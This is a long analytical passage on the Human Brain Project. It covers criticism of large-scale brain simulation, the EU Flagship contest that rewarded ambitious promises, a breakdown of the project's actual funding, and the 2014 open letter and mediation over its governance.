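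Destexhe gives the best reply, arguing that it is not misguided to explain a large system from its components. Physicists use the interactions of molecules to explain why matter is solid or liquid and how turbulence arises. He says neuroscientists have used the same method successfully. Networks of simulated neurons have accounted for aspects of decision-making, for visual illusions, and for the difference between sleeping and waking states.

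But his examples come from simplified neurons, and often from models that researchers built to explain one phenomenon. They show that higher functions can emerge from interacting cells, but not that a modeller has to copy the cells in detail, or that functions will appear when nobody has worked out which interactions produce them. Blue Brain relied on both assumptions.

Destexhe also fairly points out that the criticism applies to only a small part of the Human Brain Project, the detailed simulation. He says the neuromorphic computing work attracted few critics, if any. The project's whole-brain models were tools for interpreting brain scans and electrical recordings, and he says building them was never a goal in itself. He goes too far when he says people who ignored the rest of the project were "obviously not motivated by science". Marder's objections, for instance, concern the method,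 and she had been making similar arguments about averaging for years.

### A billion neurons, and two and a half million

Two simulations from the years after Markram's 2009 talk tested whether larger models are more capable. In November 2009 a team led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha at IBM's Almaden laboratory announced what it called a cat-scale simulation of the cortex. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. According to Modha (2009), the model had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, which made it larger than a cat's cortex and about 4.5% of the size of a human one. Each neuron was modeled as a single compartment, and a second of simulated activity took at least 83 seconds to calculate.

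IBM's models had grown two-hundredfold in three years, from 8 million neurons in December 2006. Modha extrapolated the trend in supercomputers and predicted that a human-scale simulation in near real time might be possible in 2019, the same year Markram's promise implied.

Although the simulations had grown enormously, they produced no behaviour. When Modha's team gave the model a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo, activity spread through it in patterns like those seen in real brains. The team also saw alternating active and quiet periods like those in sleep. But Modha wrote that the model was not learning the logo, and that his cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". He explained that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system.

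Some of the publicity was less careful. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had taken part, announced the work in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009). The announcement described the simulation as "near real-time" and as progress towards a computer that emulates the brain's abilities for perception and cognition.

Markram wrote angrily to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and sent copies to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him calling the work a "scam", a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical” Hoax* (2009) reports that he said any cluster of parallel computers could repeat the simulation, and that "no qualified neuroscientist on the planet" would agree it was close to a cat's brain.

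IEEE Spectrum defended Modha, reporting that he had corrected every journalist who called the model a cat brain. The Gordon Bell Prize, which he and his colleagues won for the simulation, rewards advances in supercomputing, and his team had spread the work across 147,000 processors so evenly that their loads differed by only 0.3%. His project for DARPA, the American defence research agency, was meant to lead to chips that borrow principles from the brain.

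Markram was right that a billion simplified neurons do not make a cat, as Modha himself had said. But Markram's criticism also applied to his own project. He had told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted to build a machine that would one day talk back to him and be conscious. The neurons in his simulated column were much more realistic than those in Modha's model, but the column produced no more behaviour. IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody in 2009 had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

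Three years later a much smaller model did show behaviour. Eliasmith (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, presented Spaun, which his team at the University of Waterloo in Canada had built with 2.5 million spiking neurons, about one for every 650 in IBM's simulation. Its only input is a series of small images of characters, and it answers by moving a simulated arm that writes. Showing it the letter A and a digit from 0 to 7 selects one of eight tasks:

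- copying a handwritten digit in the same style
- recognising a digit and writing it in its own style
- learning by trial and error which of three options pays best
- repeating a list from memory
- counting on from a starting number
- answering questions about a list, such as which number is in third place
- working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new case
- completing a number pattern like those in a common intelligence test

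Spaun performs all eight tasks without any changes to the model. In the memory task, for example, one group of simulated brain areas compresses the image of each digit into a pattern of spikes. Others combine that pattern with the digit's position in the list and add the result to a memory. When a question mark appears, a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, reroutes the signals to turn the memory into arm movements, one digit at a time.

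Spaun's performance was often close to that of humans. It recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98% for people. On the patterns, it got 88% right after an adjustment to make the scores comparable, while people averaged 89% on the equivalent items. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list best. In one comparison of memory accuracy, 17 of 22 average human scores fell within the 95% confidence interval of 40 runs of the model.

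| Model | Neurons | Detail of each neuron | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's cat-scale simulation, 2009 | 1.62 billion | One compartment | None |
| Spaun, 2012 | 2.5 million | Simplified spiking neuron | Eight tasks |
| Blue Brain's block of rat cortex, 2015 | About 31,000 | Hundreds of compartments | None |

Spaun has serious limits, and Eliasmith lists many of them. It cannot learn a completely new task, it cannot move its eye, and the concepts it handles are mostly the digits 0 to 9. Many brain areas are missing, and the ones it includes have too few neurons. A contributor to The Brains Blog also objected that it has no biologically plausible way to set its connection strengths. Eliasmith's paper says that a plausible learning rule can set them, but that the team used a faster optimisation method.

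The comparison isn't a clean experiment either, because Eliasmith's team designed Spaun's parts for its tasks, while Markram hoped that function would appear without design. It does show that the other models didn't lack size or detail. Spaun had a fraction of the neurons in IBM's model and was much simpler than Blue Brain's, but it could remember and count because its builders had a theory of how the parts should work together. In a remark quoted on The Brains Blog, Eliasmith dismissed the alternative as "throwing a lot of neurons together and hoping something interesting emerges". Size may still help once such a theory exists, and he expected more computing power to overcome many of Spaun's limits.

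### What would count as success

Seung thought the quarrel with IBM was a problem for Markram too. If one modeller could call another's simulation a fake, he asked, how could anyone know that Markram's was genuine? In Scientific American he called the lack of a well-defined criterion of success a potentially fatal flaw. A version of the Turing test, in which observers try to tell the simulation from the real thing, might confirm that a finished simulation was successful, but modellers also needed a way to tell whether they were getting closer, and the test would be useless for that.

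Frégnac describes an "imitation game" that the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice suggested in 2015, in which a trained observer tries to tell biological recordings from simulated ones. Modellers would add a new mechanism only if it made a difference that the observer could detect. The test would measure progress in reproducing neural activity and limit how much detail is worth including. Frégnac worries that activity can mislead. A neuron may be silent because it receives no input or because inhibition is cancelling a strong input, and a recording of its spikes looks the same in both cases.

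Eliasmith's group wanted to judge brain models by their behavior. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, they wrote that the IBM and Human Brain Project simulations "do not remember, see, move, or learn", so it is difficult to evaluate them against what is arguably the brain's purpose.

Jirsa disagrees with this standard. He argues that neuroscientists cannot yet define behaviour well enough to use it as a reference, except perhaps in simple invertebrates with fixed reflexes, and that they might not recognise realistic behaviour in a model. He regards validation as a problem for all of neuroscience. Meanwhile, he writes, a model that only reproduces brain activity can be useful. Doctors can use markers of activity to assess a patient's level of consciousness. Human Brain Project researchers had also built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help predict the outcome of surgery, and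 a large clinical trial was testing those models.

That reply is a good defence of the Human Brain Project's medical work, where a surgeon can check the prediction against what happens to the patient, but a much weaker defence of the promise to build a brain. If scientists could not say what a successful simulation would do, they had no basis for saying they would have one in ten years. Some behaviour can serve as a test. Eliasmith could compare Spaun's scores with people's because both took similar memory and reasoning tasks.

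Dudai and Evers (2014), in *To Simulate or Not to Simulate*, observed that disciplines differ in what they mean by simulation and in their goals for it. This helps explain why the argument lasted so long. A supercomputing specialist could call IBM's model a success because it ran efficiently at a record size. Blue Brain could call its column a success because the column's activity matched recordings from brain slices, but neither result would satisfy someone who expected a simulated brain to think.

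Marder credits the projects with an unplanned benefit, because the argument over them forced neuroscientists to debate seriously how to spend their money and what success in understanding the brain would look like. She doubts that the argument would have been so intense if Markram had been less charismatic or ambitious.

### The comparison with the Human Genome Project

Supporters of the Human Brain Project answered all of these objections by arguing that many biologists had also opposed the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, and had turned out to be wrong.

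Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and that its difficulties were mostly technological. Its scientists had to read about three billion chemical letters in order. They knew what a letter was and how to read one, and they could count how many remained, so faster and cheaper machines would bring them closer to finishing. The Human Brain Project had no comparable count. Its planners didn't know how many types of neuron there were or which details mattered, and they couldn't learn this by using a faster computer.

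The success of one project that drew early criticism is weak evidence that the next criticized project will succeed, because many ideas that scientists reject are bad.

Frégnac comes close to a better version of the genome project comparison in his 2021 essay. He writes that the genome project succeeded by turning a laboratory technique into an industrial process, but that its grander hopes, such as finding the causes of mental illness, turned out to be naive. Judged by those hopes, the genome project would also look disappointing, yet biologists use its sequence every day. The comparison could have been fair for a brain project that had promised only data and maps. Frégnac thinks exhaustive mapping can work for small nervous systems and even for a fly's whole brain, but he doubts that it would reveal much about the human mind.

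Defenders also compared the project with CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Richard Frackowiak, one of the project's three directors, called it "a CERN for the brain" in 2014. Frégnac and Laurent answered that CERN's shared instruments collect new data to test carefully constructed hypotheses. Frégnac adds in his essay that CERN's theorists help design experiments before anyone collects data, while the brain projects mostly gathered existing data first and left the theory for later.

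The third comparison was with the race to the Moon, which came up in the Commission's early discussions of what a Flagship might be. Frégnac objected that the Moon programme had an unmistakable test of success, the safe return of the astronauts. In 2021, the Human Brain Project's eighth year, he was still wondering what an objective test for the brain projects could be.

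## Why the funding contest rewarded the largest promise

The European Commission created the Flagship contest largely to help industry. Stefan Theil reported in Scientific American that in 2009 its officials feared Europe was falling further behind the United States in computers and digital services. In response, the Commission's digital technology department began planning a competition for projects worth at least a billion euros each. Theil called the programme "as much industrial policy as science."

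In April that year the Commission published a strategy with an example of a suitable project. A Flagship "could model and run large-scale simulations" to learn how nature processes information, and then apply the results to "future biocomputers" (quoted in web3.lu, 2013). Markram gave his TED talk three months later. He had been running Blue Brain since 2005, well before the strategy appeared, but his plan closely matched the Commission's example.

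### Six finalists and a secret jury

The contest had two rounds. According to the European Commission, researchers submitted 21 eligible proposals after a call in July 2010, and the Commission picked six. Each team then had about a year to write a full plan. Graphene and the Human Brain Project competed with proposals for robot companions, zero-power sensors, individualised medicine, and a system for understanding and managing society. The Commission asked for final proposals in July 2012 and announced the two winners in January 2013.

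The judges assessed the quality of the science and technology, the soundness of the plan, and the value to Europe through effects on science, technology, society and the economy. Frégnac and Laurent write that the size of the scientific community involved also counted, and that more than 240 laboratories were initially expected to join the Human Brain Project. A team could do better on value by promising more, and on community size by recruiting more laboratories. Only the criterion of a sound plan gave the judges a reason to mark down a promise the team probably couldn't keep, and to apply it they had to estimate how likely the team was to succeed.

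Suppose one team promises a benefit worth 10 and has a 50% chance of delivering it, while another promises 100 and has a 2% chance. The first proposal is worth more on average, because 10 × 0.5 = 5 and 100 × 0.02 = 2. Judges who can't tell the two chances apart will choose the second because it promises more.

Few of the judges could make the estimate for a simulated brain. Scientific American reported that the jury had 25 members from all over Europe, at least one of them a neuroscientist and the rest from other fields. A shortage of neuroscientists is understandable, since the panel also had to assess robots, sensors and materials, and 25 people spread over six finalists is about four each. But the Commission kept the names secret even after the decision, so outsiders couldn't find out who had assessed the biology or whether any judge had a stake in the result. It told the magazine that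 it wanted to prevent "repercussions on the personal and professional life of the experts". That is a reasonable concern, and many reviewers of small grants are anonymous too, but secrecy does more harm when one decision directs a large part of a continent's spending on a field.

In 2014 the Commission called the selection process open, transparent and a success. The outside experts it appointed to review the Flagships were less satisfied. In *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation*, Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues (2017) wrote that the process "needs openness and transparency" and that national authorities should commit before the Commission settles on the topics. The plans for the next contest were more explicit about the judges' expertise. According to *Future Flagships Call for preparatory actions* (2017), from FLAG-ERA, the network of national funders that supports the Flagships, the judges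 would cover the relevant disciplines and include people with experience of "big science" projects. In the first round, five experts would assess each proposal without ranking it against the others.

### How the promises grew

Like Markram, other applicants made grand claims. When the finalists were announced, people were already comparing the Flagships with the Apollo programme. Paolo Dario, who led the robot companions proposal, said in Physics Today's *Europe to invest billions in multinational science initiatives* (2011) that his team wanted to do something "more useful than going to the Moon."

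Christoph Ebell, who became the Human Brain Project's executive director after the leadership dispute, told Scientific American how such claims build up. At a meeting, someone tells the scientists to write up their plan in a more exciting way. "Then you start promising more, and everyone starts repeating it, even the scientists," he said. He called this "a feedback loop" and thought the amount of money at stake made it very effective. Officials needed an exciting project to justify an unusually large budget, politicians wanted something to announce, and applicants who offered such a project improved their chances. Repetition also made the claim sound more established without adding evidence. Commercial incentives could drive a similar loop in AI.

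Ebell had an interest in blaming the system he inherited, but Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, reached a similar view. He told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that it was "not clear" the project would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". O'Leary was guessing, since Markram never competed with a proposal that offered the same databases and software without the simulated brain.

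Many of the scientists involved seem not to have believed the promise. In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) writes that most participants were convinced from the start that nobody was likely to simulate a complete human brain in ten years. He explains that Flagships were supposed to be "blue-sky" research at the limits of what was feasible, and that delivering what the teams had promised was "probably, in most minds, not mandatory". He cites no survey, and he had been a critic for years. But he and Laurent had already admitted in 2014 to joining with similar doubts, so his account isn't just hindsight.

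They had practical reasons to join anyway. Frégnac and Laurent recalled that such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again, and that many scientists feared a large brain project would draw money away from other research. Joining gave a laboratory some protection against that loss, while staying out and objecting in public risked losing funding and helping a team from another field win. The jury would therefore have seen a long list of participating laboratories, which looked like support for the ten-year goal, even though many of their scientists mainly supported the funding.

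Frégnac thinks vague and striking language also had its uses. It attracts the public and investors, and its ambiguity lets administrators avoid blame if a project misses its original goals. The phrase "building a digital brain" could cover the different things people behind the Human Brain Project wanted from it. Frégnac lists neuroscientists looking for money for risky research, theoreticians who wanted a huge database, computer scientists who wanted faster machines and politicians in search of a banner.

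The plan changed again after it won the contest. According to Frégnac, the document that Markram and EPFL finally agreed with the Commission was quite different from the entry. It put more weight on databases and supercomputing and placed information technology ahead of brain science. He thinks the changes were probably meant to suit the Commission's technology department and to reduce pressure from opponents of animal experiments. The negotiators could have publicly withdrawn the ten-year promise at the same time, but in September 2014 the Commission was still describing a realistic model of the brain by 2023.

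None of these accounts comes from a member of the jury. A proper test of whether the contest favoured large promises would compare the claims in all 21 proposals with the Commission's choices. Graphene's victory counts against the simplest version of the idea, because that team won with a plan to find industrial uses for a material that already existed. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the contest rewarded expected impact and had only a weak check on whether a team could deliver it, so an applicant gained more than it risked by making a very ambitious promise.

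### What happened to the billion euros

The prize was easy to overstate. On 23 January 2013, *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (Abbott, *Nature*, 2013) reported that the Commission would give each winner half a billion euros. Five days later the Commission's press release, which appears in Fierce Biotech's *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), announced that the winners were "set to receive one billion euros each". The Commission's notice on CORDIS used the more careful wording "up to one billion euro".

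Abbott's figure covered only the Commission's half of the funding. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner in charge, told reporters she was confident that the full sum would be available despite Europe's financial crisis, Swissinfo reported. Patrick Aebischer, the president of EPFL, pointed out that even the full €1 billion was only €100 million a year, compared with about €200 billion a year spent on brain research worldwide.

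Even the Commission's half was not guaranteed. Its budget rules did not allow it to commit ten years of funding at once, so it signed a framework agreement that provided no money and invited the consortium to apply for a new grant about every two years. The amount of each grant depended on the available budget, the quality of the proposal and the project's performance.

The European Commission gave the Human Brain Project €54 million for its opening phase, and Carrozza and colleagues put the next grant at €89 million. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase* (2018) reports €88 million for the following two years, and Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) reports €150 million for the last phase. In January 2018 the project also won a separate €50 million grant, half of it from the EU, for supercomputing tools and data storage.

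| Period | Purpose | EU funding (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | Opening phase | 54 |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | First operational phase | 89 |
| Awarded January 2018 | Supercomputing and data storage | 25 |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | Second operational phase | 88 |
| 2020 to 2023 | Final phase | 150 |
| **Total** | | **406** |

The total is exactly the €406 million that *Nature* reported as the EU's share. In June 2018, before the final grant was signed, two of the project's leaders gave their funders the same estimate of EU funding for the whole decade (Mortensen and Lippert, 2018, *HBP Flagship state of play*).

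The grants therefore support the breakdown in the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit*, in which €406 million of the €607 million total is EU money and the rest includes partner contributions. Pipa and colleagues mistakenly called the whole sum EU funding. The Commission granted €38 million for EBRAINS in January 2024, after the project had ended.

Subtracting one figure from the other leaves €201 million from partners. The original plan was for each side to contribute about €500 million. The EU paid 81% of its share and the partners paid 40% of theirs, so the project received 61% of the advertised billion. "Partner contributions" could include what the core institutions spent on their own staff and equipment as well as money for partnering projects, so outside groups may have raised less than €201 million.

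The partners' half of the funding was always less certain. Scientists had to win grants from their own national agencies or private funders, and then the Human Brain Project's management had to accept them. Frégnac and Laurent called this money "entirely hypothetical" in 2014. A year later, few member states had committed any, and Carrozza and colleagues found in 2017 that linking national and private funding to the Flagships was "more difficult than expected". By the end, there were 76 partnering projects. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, institutions outside Europe led 13 of them.

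The amount spent on administration is harder to find out. Frégnac cites an early estimate of 7% to 8%, or €70 to €80 million of the planned €1 billion, which would have equaled the entire budget for theoretical neuroscience. He writes that the project filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start and that participating institutions also took overheads from their grants, but he couldn't reconstruct the real total.

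### Graphene, the BRAIN Initiative and the Human Genome Project

Graphene is the closest comparison because it won the same contest before the same jury. It also seems to have received similar funding. The European Office of Cyprus's *European Commission has published reports on the ten-year achievements* gives the two Flagships a combined budget of €1.2 billion, which leaves about €600 million for Graphene.

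The Graphene Flagship differed from the Human Brain Project in its goals and organisation. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and its properties were already known when the contest began. The Flagship's task was to turn it into products such as flexible electronics and better batteries, and a quarter of its partners were companies as early as 2014. Chalmers University in Sweden coordinated the work loosely, and the leaders of all the subprojects sat on the executive board. In the Human Brain Project, three scientists held most of the power, which led to conflicts of interest.

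Frégnac reports that the Graphene Flagship delivered 60% to 70% of the specific applications it had promised. He also cites a study that credits the project with a projected €3.8 billion of economic output and 38,400 jobs between 2014 and 2030. The Flagship commissioned that study, and much of the benefit was still a forecast, so the count of applications is better evidence.

The American BRAIN Initiative worked in the same field as the Human Brain Project and began with similar rhetoric. President Obama announced it in April 2013 as "the next great American project", and many neuroscientists complained that it was badly thought out and would take money from other research. In response, the National Institute of Mental Health, one of the agencies in charge, put the initiative on hold and named a panel of 15 brain experts, who spent a year holding public workshops to decide what it should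 do. The panel settled on developing better tools to monitor, measure and stimulate the brain, and many teams now compete for grants through ordinary peer review.

The Human Brain Project also had a year for planning, but the applicants used it to write a bid. Frégnac and Laurent say this work took place at EPFL, Markram's institution. In 2011, theoreticians clashed with Markram over the plan, and as a result Germany's Bernstein centres and the Gatsby unit in London, both leading groups in computational neuroscience, withdrew before the grant began. The project thus lost some of its best-qualified European critics, whereas the American programme had given its critics a way to change it from inside.

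The Human Genome Project ran for 13 years from 1990 and cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars. Its two American founders, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, could express the task as a unit price of about a dollar for each of the genome's three billion letters. That price is crude, because the budget paid for more than sequencing, but the planners of the Human Brain Project could not work out even a crude unit price for a simulated brain.

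| Project | Main goal | How it was organised |
|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | Computing platforms and a simulated human brain | Three directors, chosen through a contest with a secret jury |
| Graphene | Products from a known material | Loose coordination and a board of all subproject leaders, chosen through the same contest |
| BRAIN Initiative | Tools for studying the brain | Expert panel and public workshops, then competing grants |
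| Human Genome Project | The complete sequence of human DNA | Joint programme of two US agencies |

The secret jury and the large budget can't have been enough to cause the Human Brain Project's troubles, since Graphene had both and avoided those troubles. An uncertain scientific goal wasn't enough either, because the BRAIN Initiative was also trying to advance a science with no settled theory. The remaining possible causes are that the Human Brain Project depended on one scientist's vision, attached a date to it and concentrated control among a few people.

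Four cases can't separate the effects of those three suspected causes, because the project had all of them at once. Even four yes-or-no factors have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and four projects can cover at most four of them. Hindsight also biases the usual choice of cases. People discuss the Human Genome Project because it worked, and Scientific American praised the BRAIN Initiative in 2015, when it was only two years old. The projects' achievements can't be measured on a common scale either, because finishing a sequence, selling products and satisfying neuroscientists are different kinds of success.

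If O'Leary's remark means that no government would pay for large-scale brain research without an extreme goal, the BRAIN Initiative is evidence against it. The American agencies kept their funding after replacing a vague ambition with a programme to build tools. They still had to present the programme as new. Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said that members of Congress always asked him what the new idea was and didn't want to pay for "more of the same."

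## The open letter, the mediation and the change of leadership

Eight months after the Human Brain Project began, its three directors, Markram, Frackowiak and Meier, decided to drop the study of cognition from its next phase. Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist who had won that year's Brain Prize, led the cognition subproject, which studied how the brain makes decisions and how it produces and controls emotions. According to slides that the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared for its national funders, one of the subproject's early findings was that people can use nearly optimal statistical calculations both to make a choice and to judge their confidence in it.

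### The cut

Planning for the second phase had begun in January 2014, three months after the launch. Science on the Net's *Row hits flagship brain plan* quotes Dehaene as seeing "no need to rewrite the project only months after it came into existence". He withdrew from the second phase on 30 May, saying he lacked confidence in the management and some of its decisions. In June the project sent the Commission a framework proposal for the next round of funding that left out his subproject.

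The cut affected 18 laboratories. The critics who protested to the Commission that summer wrote that the project had deleted the laboratories, while Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the subproject's 18 principal investigators had resigned. Markram disputed both versions. In *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, a BBC report stored by News Sniffer, he says of the cognitive projects, "Those projects are still there, their leader is there."

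Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014) helps explain the disagreement. The new plan linked some of the cognitive work to the partnering projects, which the core grant did not fund. Cognition therefore stayed in the plan, but its researchers would have had to find their own money. Their leader had already left the second phase.

The cut mattered for the science as well as for the laboratories. Critics already complained that the project's simulations had no hypotheses to test, and experiments on memory or decision-making are one of the few sources of behaviour that a simulated brain could try to reproduce. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the committee that later examined the dispute thought that leaving out these scientists undermined the aim of combining and validating different approaches to simulating the brain.

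### The letter and its demands

Neuroscientists Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva wrote the protest, the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They sent it to the Commission on 7 July 2014 with 154 signatures. Mainen later told Nautilus that he and Pouget had not created the discontent but had "tapped into" it.

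The first signatories came from across Europe and from Israel, and 11 of them, including Mainen, worked at his institute. The list also included Laurent, the theorist Peter Dayan of University College London, and Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize later that year. Dehaene did not sign. More people signed online, bringing the total, including students, to more than 700 within three weeks and eventually to more than 800.

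The signatories called the project's goal noble and deserving of large collective investment. But they objected that many laboratories had refused to join at the start because the approach was too narrow, and that each later departure had narrowed it further. They doubted that such a project could be the centre of Europe's work on the brain.

The Commission was about to review the first phase and the plan for the second, so most of the demands concerned that review. The signatories wanted the process to be open and the reviewers to be named publicly. They also wanted members of the review panel to sit on an external steering committee throughout the next funding period, to check that the project carried out the panel's recommendations.

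If the review could not meet these conditions, the signatories wanted the Commission and member states to move the money to broad neuroscience funding. They favored grants for individual investigators, for example through the European Research Council, the EU's agency for basic research. If the Commission refused that too, they pledged not to apply for partnering projects and to urge their colleagues to do the same.

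The demand to move the money deserves some suspicion, because many of the signatories could have applied for the grants they were recommending. Self-interest is a weaker objection to the demands for public reviewers and an outside steering committee, which would not have brought the signatories any money.

### Why the boycott threat had force

A boycott by researchers could reduce the Human Brain Project's funding despite its large public grant, because half of its planned budget depended on scientists choosing to apply for partnering projects. If half of this partner money had not come in, the project would have lost a quarter of its planned budget. The signatories could cause such a loss by not applying.

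They could also withhold data. The project intended to build its models mostly from existing measurements, and Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could "leave the planned databases empty". The project could have bought more computers with its core grant, but it still depended on the laboratories that had made the recordings to share them.

Markram unintentionally drew attention to this weakness when the BBC asked whether the project would take money from smaller neuroscience projects. He said its core funds came from information technology. "It's a computing project," he said. "The money doesn't even come from neuroscience." Mainen called this sleight of hand, because the partners' half would come mainly from national science budgets. Markram's description was accurate for the Commission's half but not for the partners' half, which neuroscientists could withhold.

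The threat was limited because the pledge bound only the people who signed it, and researchers in computing and robotics could still apply. Meier, who led the computing side, said his section was happy with how the directors ran the project and suggested that biologists were less accustomed to projects of this size than physicists were.

The project's leaders nevertheless took the danger seriously. Ebell's slides from March 2016, *HBP update*, described the events of 2014 and early 2015 as "significant, existential challenges". Research Professional News reported that the mediators found financial pressure from reduced EU funding, wider scientific goals and the reluctance of national agencies to become partners. That reluctance left the project more exposed to a boycott, but it does not prove that the boycott worked, because the agencies may have had other reasons for hesitating.

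### The project's reply

The project's members replied that they were "saddened" by the letter, which they felt divided the field. According to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, they accepted that the signatories had important concerns and invited them to a direct scientific exchange. They added that the project was "not a funding mechanism" and could not include all worthy research at every stage.

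Markram was more combative. He said the critics represented a minority of the project's participants and that complaints about a lack of transparency were "entirely groundless". The project's own advisory boards disagreed with him. They acknowledged that the tensions had arisen partly from management that was not transparent, and they proposed two changes, which he agreed to make:

- The leaders of the 13 scientific subprojects would elect the chair, who could not lead a subproject, to avoid a conflict of interest.
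- The same group would elect the executive committee, for terms of no more than three years.

Mainen did not think this was enough. He wanted the project to represent all its members and the wider community of neuroscientists, but the advisory boards had dealt only with how the project's leaders were chosen.

The Commission at first declined to take a side on the science. Robert Madelin, the official responsible for its digital programmes, said that the project's scope "is a matter for the project itself" (Science|Business, *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU*, 2014). He promised that independent experts would examine its governance in September.

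In criticism published that month, Frégnac and Laurent accused the project's leaders of deflecting complaints. They worried that some partners had never seen the 180-page draft of the next agreement, and that few knew of a plan for a private Swiss foundation to exploit the project's commercial opportunities. They thought the Commission could remove neuroscience from the project and rename it, split it into a technology half and a neuroscience half, or restore the experimental work under new governance. They expected the last option to be the hardest.

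The Commission's experts chose something close to that last option. In September they recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back in line with the original proposal, as Swissinfo reported. Philippe Gillet became president of the project's board of directors that month.

### Who started the mediation, and when

Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre, chaired a mediation that began in the same weeks. Accounts conflict on how it began. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* says Markram started it in March 2015. Research Professional News says the Commission requested the mediation report, and Gènéthique says the Commission appointed the mediator.

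The Human Brain Project started the mediation itself, according to the best-placed sources. The European Commission (2015) could easily have claimed the credit, but wrote in an October 2015 statement that the project "launched an independent mediation process". In Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015), Mainen, an opponent of the project, also said that the project had organised the mediation. Pipa and colleagues add that several stakeholders had asked for a mediation and that the board of directors formally began it in September 2014.

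The mediation probably began in September, because Gènéthique reported the mediator's appointment on 17 September. The project's slides, however, date the board's decision to October. Markram could not have begun the mediation in March 2015, because the committee was finishing its work by then.

Pipa and colleagues make a second error by dating the mediation report to 15 March 2014, four months before the open letter and six months before their own date for the start of the mediation. The press release in their footnote is from 2015. According to the Commission, the project's management accepted the recommendations on 19 March 2015, and the mediator then published the full report. Research Professional News also dates the publication to 19 March 2015. The mistake may have come from the project's own documents, since its slides also put both March 2015 reviews in 2014.

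### The Commission's own review

The Commission published its review two weeks before the mediators' report. Its 19 experts had met for three days in Brussels to assess the project's first year. The Commission official Thierry van der Pyl summarises their first findings in Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP*. The experts expected the project's computing tools to change how neuroscientists work, but they wanted careful engineering of the platforms, many outside users and a more efficient organisation. They also considered cognitive experiments "fundamental" for modelling the brain.

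The final version, from 3 March 2015, was blunter. In *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, Grant quotes the experts' recommendation that decision-making become "simple, fair, and transparent". The experts also told the project to state its goals realistically and "to avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", and gave it until June to make improvements.

Both sides claimed support from the review. Pouget said the reviewers were "making the exact same points we have made". Gillet said it was not entirely negative, and the project later described it in slides as a positive review that had ranked the project as good. These readings are compatible, because a project can meet its early software targets while its leaders make decisions badly and promise too much.

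The Commission had not met the signatories' demand for named reviewers. Scientific American reported that only the Commission and the project knew who was on the panel, and that the jury in the Flagship contest had been secret too. The magazine also found the panel much less explicit about the governance problems than the mediators were.

### What the mediators found about money and control

Marquardt's committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project and from Europe and beyond. Some were experts in brain science and others in running large research programmes. Their task was to propose a new governance structure and a balanced scientific programme. In a 53-page report, all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point.

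Scientific American does not name the two dissenters or give their reasons. They may have thought the report too harsh or too lenient, or objected to only one part of it, so their votes cannot count as support for Markram.

Some committee members already had a stake in the dispute. Dayan had been among the first 154 people to sign the open letter, and the Gatsby unit, which he directed, had left the project before the grant began. Marquardt's centre hosted one of the project's supercomputers, which gave him a reason to want the project to survive. A committee drawn from both sides could have split evenly, but 25 of 27 agreed. This is fairly strong evidence that the complaints were sound, though it would be stronger if no member had taken a public position beforehand.

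The mediators found conflicts of interest throughout the project's governance. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and through it the distribution of money among 112 institutions. Some of that money went to the projects of Markram and several other board members. When subprojects share a fixed budget, a director who votes to cut another subproject's funding frees money that could go to his own.

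Organisations usually guard against directors favouring their own work by having advisers who are independent of the leader. The mediators found that Markram, the main director, was "a member of all the advisory boards" and also reported to them. An adviser who thought the directors were favouring their own work would have had to raise this on a board that included him. The subproject leaders depended on the directors for funding, so they could not easily correct them either.

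None of this shows that the directors cut cognitive neuroscience to enrich their own groups. They may have honestly believed that a computing project should concentrate on computing platforms. But they also stood to gain from the decision, and outsiders had no independent body they could trust to judge which reason mattered more.

Two of the mediators held the Commission responsible for allowing this. Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich, told Scientific American that the real problem was "the decision-making process at the E.U." Dayan said he could not remember a project of this size being managed so badly. "Governance of large science projects is not rocket science," he said. Frégnac and Laurent had raised the same issue in 2014. They argued that agencies with experienced managers, such as CERN, usually run projects of this complexity, but the Commission had given nearly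 all the power to one university and three scientists, two of whom worked there.

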